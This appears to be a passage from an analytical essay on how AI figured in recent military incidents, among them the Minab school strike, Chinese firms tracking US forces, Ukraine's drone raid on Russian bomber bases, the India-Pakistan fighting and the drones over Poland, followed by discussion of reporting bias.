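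In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* reported that the warnings appeared in the software staff used to develop targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the finding that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

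The two later accounts are compatible. Staff seem to have relied on software for a check it did not make, and their commanders ignored a software warning. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. AI probably contributed speed and misplaced confidence, but the speed also had other causes. According to Bloomberg's sources, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

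A better check would have taken a reasonable amount of time. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have done this work beforehand.

The school strike crossed no geographic threshold, because the United States was already bombing Iran. It may have hardened Iranian attitudes, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the whole war. The same kind of mistake can draw in an outside power. Barnes and colleagues compare the strike with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the CIA gave the military faulty data based partly on old maps. Three Chinese citizens died, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. The two governments contained the crisis after President Bill Clinton apologised.

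Nothing stopped the Minab strike in time. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI could work well for comparing old and new images, but it may also encourage people to check less. Suppose reviewers alone miss 20 per cent of wrongly listed targets. If software catches 90 per cent of them, and reviewers who trust it catch only 30 per cent of the rest, together they miss 7 per cent. But if the software also lets staff process four times as many targets, the number of mistakes that get through rises by 40 per cent.

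### Chinese firms that tracked US forces

Before and during the Iran war, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, used AI to analyse satellite images and other data on American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that posts based on its work showed the routes of two US aircraft carriers and the types and numbers of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Anyone with access to social media, including Iranian officers, could read the posts.

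MizarVision's software may be less capable than the company advertises. The company does not disclose its data sources, and a person familiar with its platform said it had no real-time access to American satellite images. MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up against Venezuela months before US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, yet the operation apparently surprised the Chinese government. Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it called a recording of two American stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. US officials doubted that the firm could intercept such signals.

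Although the posts involved no use of force across a border, they raised the question of whether a company from a neutral country had joined the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not connect them to any Iranian attack. Iran may also have had a better source, since Russia was reportedly giving it targeting information. AI made the tracking quicker and cheaper, but it is unclear whether this changed the fighting.

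The US government responded cautiously. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that adversaries were passing on information they should not, and that American forces moved things around in response. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Washington also asked for a halt to the distribution of satellite images. Moving aircraft is much less risky than confronting China over a private company. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Beijing can benefit from such firms and still deny responsibility for them.

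The Soviet pilots in Korea gave Moscow a similar way to deny involvement, but Washington could keep quiet about them, which it could not do about viral posts. A House committee publicly called the Chinese technology sector an imminent threat to American troops. If a Chinese company had published a hangar's location and an Iranian missile had hit the hangar the next day, American politicians would probably have demanded a response against China, even without evidence that Iran had used the post.

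### Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several air bases in Russia with 117 small drones. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled the drones into the country on lorries, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those.

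The drones were only partly autonomous. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own pilot, and the pilots flew them remotely over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and the warheads detonated automatically when they reached their designated targets. People had already chosen which bases and kinds of aircraft to attack. Ukraine has not published enough to show how many hits depended on AI, and the SBU had a reason to make its technology sound advanced.

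The attack extended the war to bases that Ukraine had never hit before and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had used these aircraft to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so the attack was a clear case of entanglement. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on important military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia instead responded with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, as it had often done before. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the day after the strikes, as planned.

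AI did not cause this escalation, because the operation depended mainly on the lorries and about 18 months of secret preparation. AI may have helped some drones get through after they lost contact. Ukraine had been attacking bomber bases with larger drones since December 2022, and Russia had not used nuclear weapons then either. The distance and scale of the 2025 operation were new.

Russia had other reasons to avoid a nuclear response. Its land-based missiles and submarines were intact, so the losses did not threaten its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It could also have lost the support of China and India by using nuclear weapons. A country with only a few bombers and no missile submarines might have responded very differently to the same attack.

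The operation also exposes a weakness in limits based on range. These drones could fly only a short distance on their own, so a treaty inspector might reasonably have classed them as battlefield weapons, but lorries brought them within reach of bases on the other side of a continent.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as militant camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian jets, and India later acknowledged losses without giving a number. Over the next three days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India attacked air-defence radars and then air bases, and Pakistan struck Indian bases. A ceasefire began on 10 May.

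Crewed aircraft on both sides apparently stayed in their own airspace throughout the 2025 fighting, as Indian aircraft had at Kargil in 1999. At Kargil, that restraint had kept the fighting in one part of Kashmir. In 2025 it no longer did much to limit where the damage occurred, because the aircraft fired long-range missiles across the border.

AI is not known to have caused any step in the escalation. India used the Harop, an Israeli-made drone that can circle over an area and dive at a source of radar signals, either autonomously or guided by an operator. This requires a suitable sensor but not modern AI. An Indian general said later that year that the army had used AI software to combine intelligence and identify threats. Neither government has linked a particular strike to such software.

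Drones may have restrained the fighting by letting each side respond without risking pilots. They may also have made the fighting easier to continue, since drone attacks on radars helped to expose the air bases that India struck next. In four days, the targets went from alleged militant camps to major air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Without a similar crisis in which neither side had drones, it is impossible to say which effect was stronger.

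The fighting ended after the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations spoke by telephone. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India said the two armies had settled it directly. Either way, the officers had an existing line and were both willing to use it. A deepfake video from the crisis showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. There is no sign that it influenced either government.

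### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025 Russia attacked Ukraine with about 415 drones, and around 20 entered Poland, some through Belarus. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them. It was the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over the alliance's territory.

Many of the drones that entered Poland were Gerberas, cheap decoys made largely of foam that typically follow a programmed route by satellite navigation. There is no public evidence that AI chose their course, so the case concerns borders and navigation rather than AI. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, Belarus blamed electronic jamming, and President Trump said it might have been a mistake.

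The number of drones that entered Poland suggests that the incursion was deliberate but does not prove it. If each of the 415 drones in the attack had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of straying into Poland, about 0.4 would cross on average, and 20 crossings would be practically impossible. But jamming can mislead many drones at once, so their errors would not be independent. An investigator would need the drones' programmed routes. Recovered electronics might reveal these, but Russia had no reason to share them.

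Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. Nobody had died, and a missile from a Polish fighter had probably hit the worst-damaged house, according to Polish press reports. The response was restrained, like that of the wargame teams that had lost only a drone, although NATO was responding to an intrusion rather than a loss.

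Nine days later, three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace for about 12 minutes. NATO aircraft escorted them out without firing, and Estonia also asked for consultations. The fact that the drones over Poland had no crew therefore cannot fully explain NATO's caution there. NATO was more willing to shoot at the drones, but it avoided a wider clash with Russia in both cases.

### Which limits failed

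The limits on machines, military effects, data and command, and other countries' people failed in different combinations.

| Case | Machines | Military effects | Data and command | Other countries' people | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cargo ship | Stayed in the region | A clash with China was possible | Intelligence came from Hawaii | Chinese ship and crew | Started the chain |
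| School in Minab | Stayed in the region | No known wider effect | Target data came from a US agency | None known among the dead | Disputed; probably speed and misplaced trust |
| Tracking of US forces | Stayed in the region | Not established | Analysis took place in China | Chinese companies | Central to the tracking |
| Russian bomber bases | Reached Siberia | Damaged nuclear-capable bombers | Pilots used Russian phone networks | None known | Probably minor |
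| India and Pakistan | Went well beyond Kashmir | Reached major air bases | Unclear | None known | No known part in the escalation |
| Drones over Poland | Entered NATO territory | NATO reinforced its border | Unclear | Polish residents and NATO pilots | None known |

In the three cases where AI played the largest part, the machines stayed in the region, but the data or the people who handled it were elsewhere. In the other three, weapons crossed a boundary, but AI played little or no part. Six prominent cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they suggest that a geofence would have done little to prevent the AI failures. In the case of the ship, it would have been more useful to require every intelligence report to state which parts a chatbot produced. In the case of the school, staff needed a link between two databases.

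The error about the ship, which involved China, also shows why it is hard to keep outside powers out of a conflict in a region that hosts much of the world's trade. An analyst in the Gulf may have to assess ships from dozens of countries, and misidentifying any of them could cause a dispute with an outside power.

### Reporting bias

The public learns about military AI mainly when something goes badly wrong or somebody leaks information. A cancelled operation is harder to discover than a destroyed school because it leaves mostly classified messages instead of wreckage, witnesses and satellite images. The ship incident became public only because several people spoke to CNN months later.

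An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose AI contributes to 100 serious intelligence errors. Officials catch 90 in time, and ten lead to a harmful attack. If one in 50 of the caught errors and nine in ten of the harmful ones become public, the press will report roughly two near misses and nine attacks. Readers would conclude that more than 80 per cent of such errors end in harm, although the true share is 10 per cent. They would also greatly underestimate how often errors occur, because they would see only 11 of the 100.

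Secrecy can also hide harmful attacks. Associated Press (2026) reported that by July 2026, more than 120 days after the school strike, the administration had neither accepted blame nor released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the inquiry and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The restrictions could also have prevented officers who were still planning strikes from learning from the inquiry. Trump suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated".

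The people who describe these incidents also have reasons to give AI too much or too little credit. A company such as MizarVision gains customers by exaggerating what its software can do, and the SBU gains prestige in the same way. After a disaster, officers may prefer to blame the software, and its maker may prefer to blame the data. Both explanations are partly true in the case of the school, which makes it harder to divide the responsibility.

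Restraint is even less likely to become public than a near miss. A commander who sees a doubtful recommendation and asks for another photograph has nothing to announce, and a government that decides to overlook a foreign drone may prefer to keep the decision secret. Researchers therefore cannot compare AI-related crises with the occasions when the same systems worked or people overruled them. They also cannot count the crises that better information prevented.

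One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in American intelligence, but gave no public count. Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked inspectors general to find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Even with a complete list of failures, the inspectors could not calculate a failure rate without knowing how many AI-assisted reports the military used in the same period, how many it checked, and how many it withdrew before anyone acted on them.
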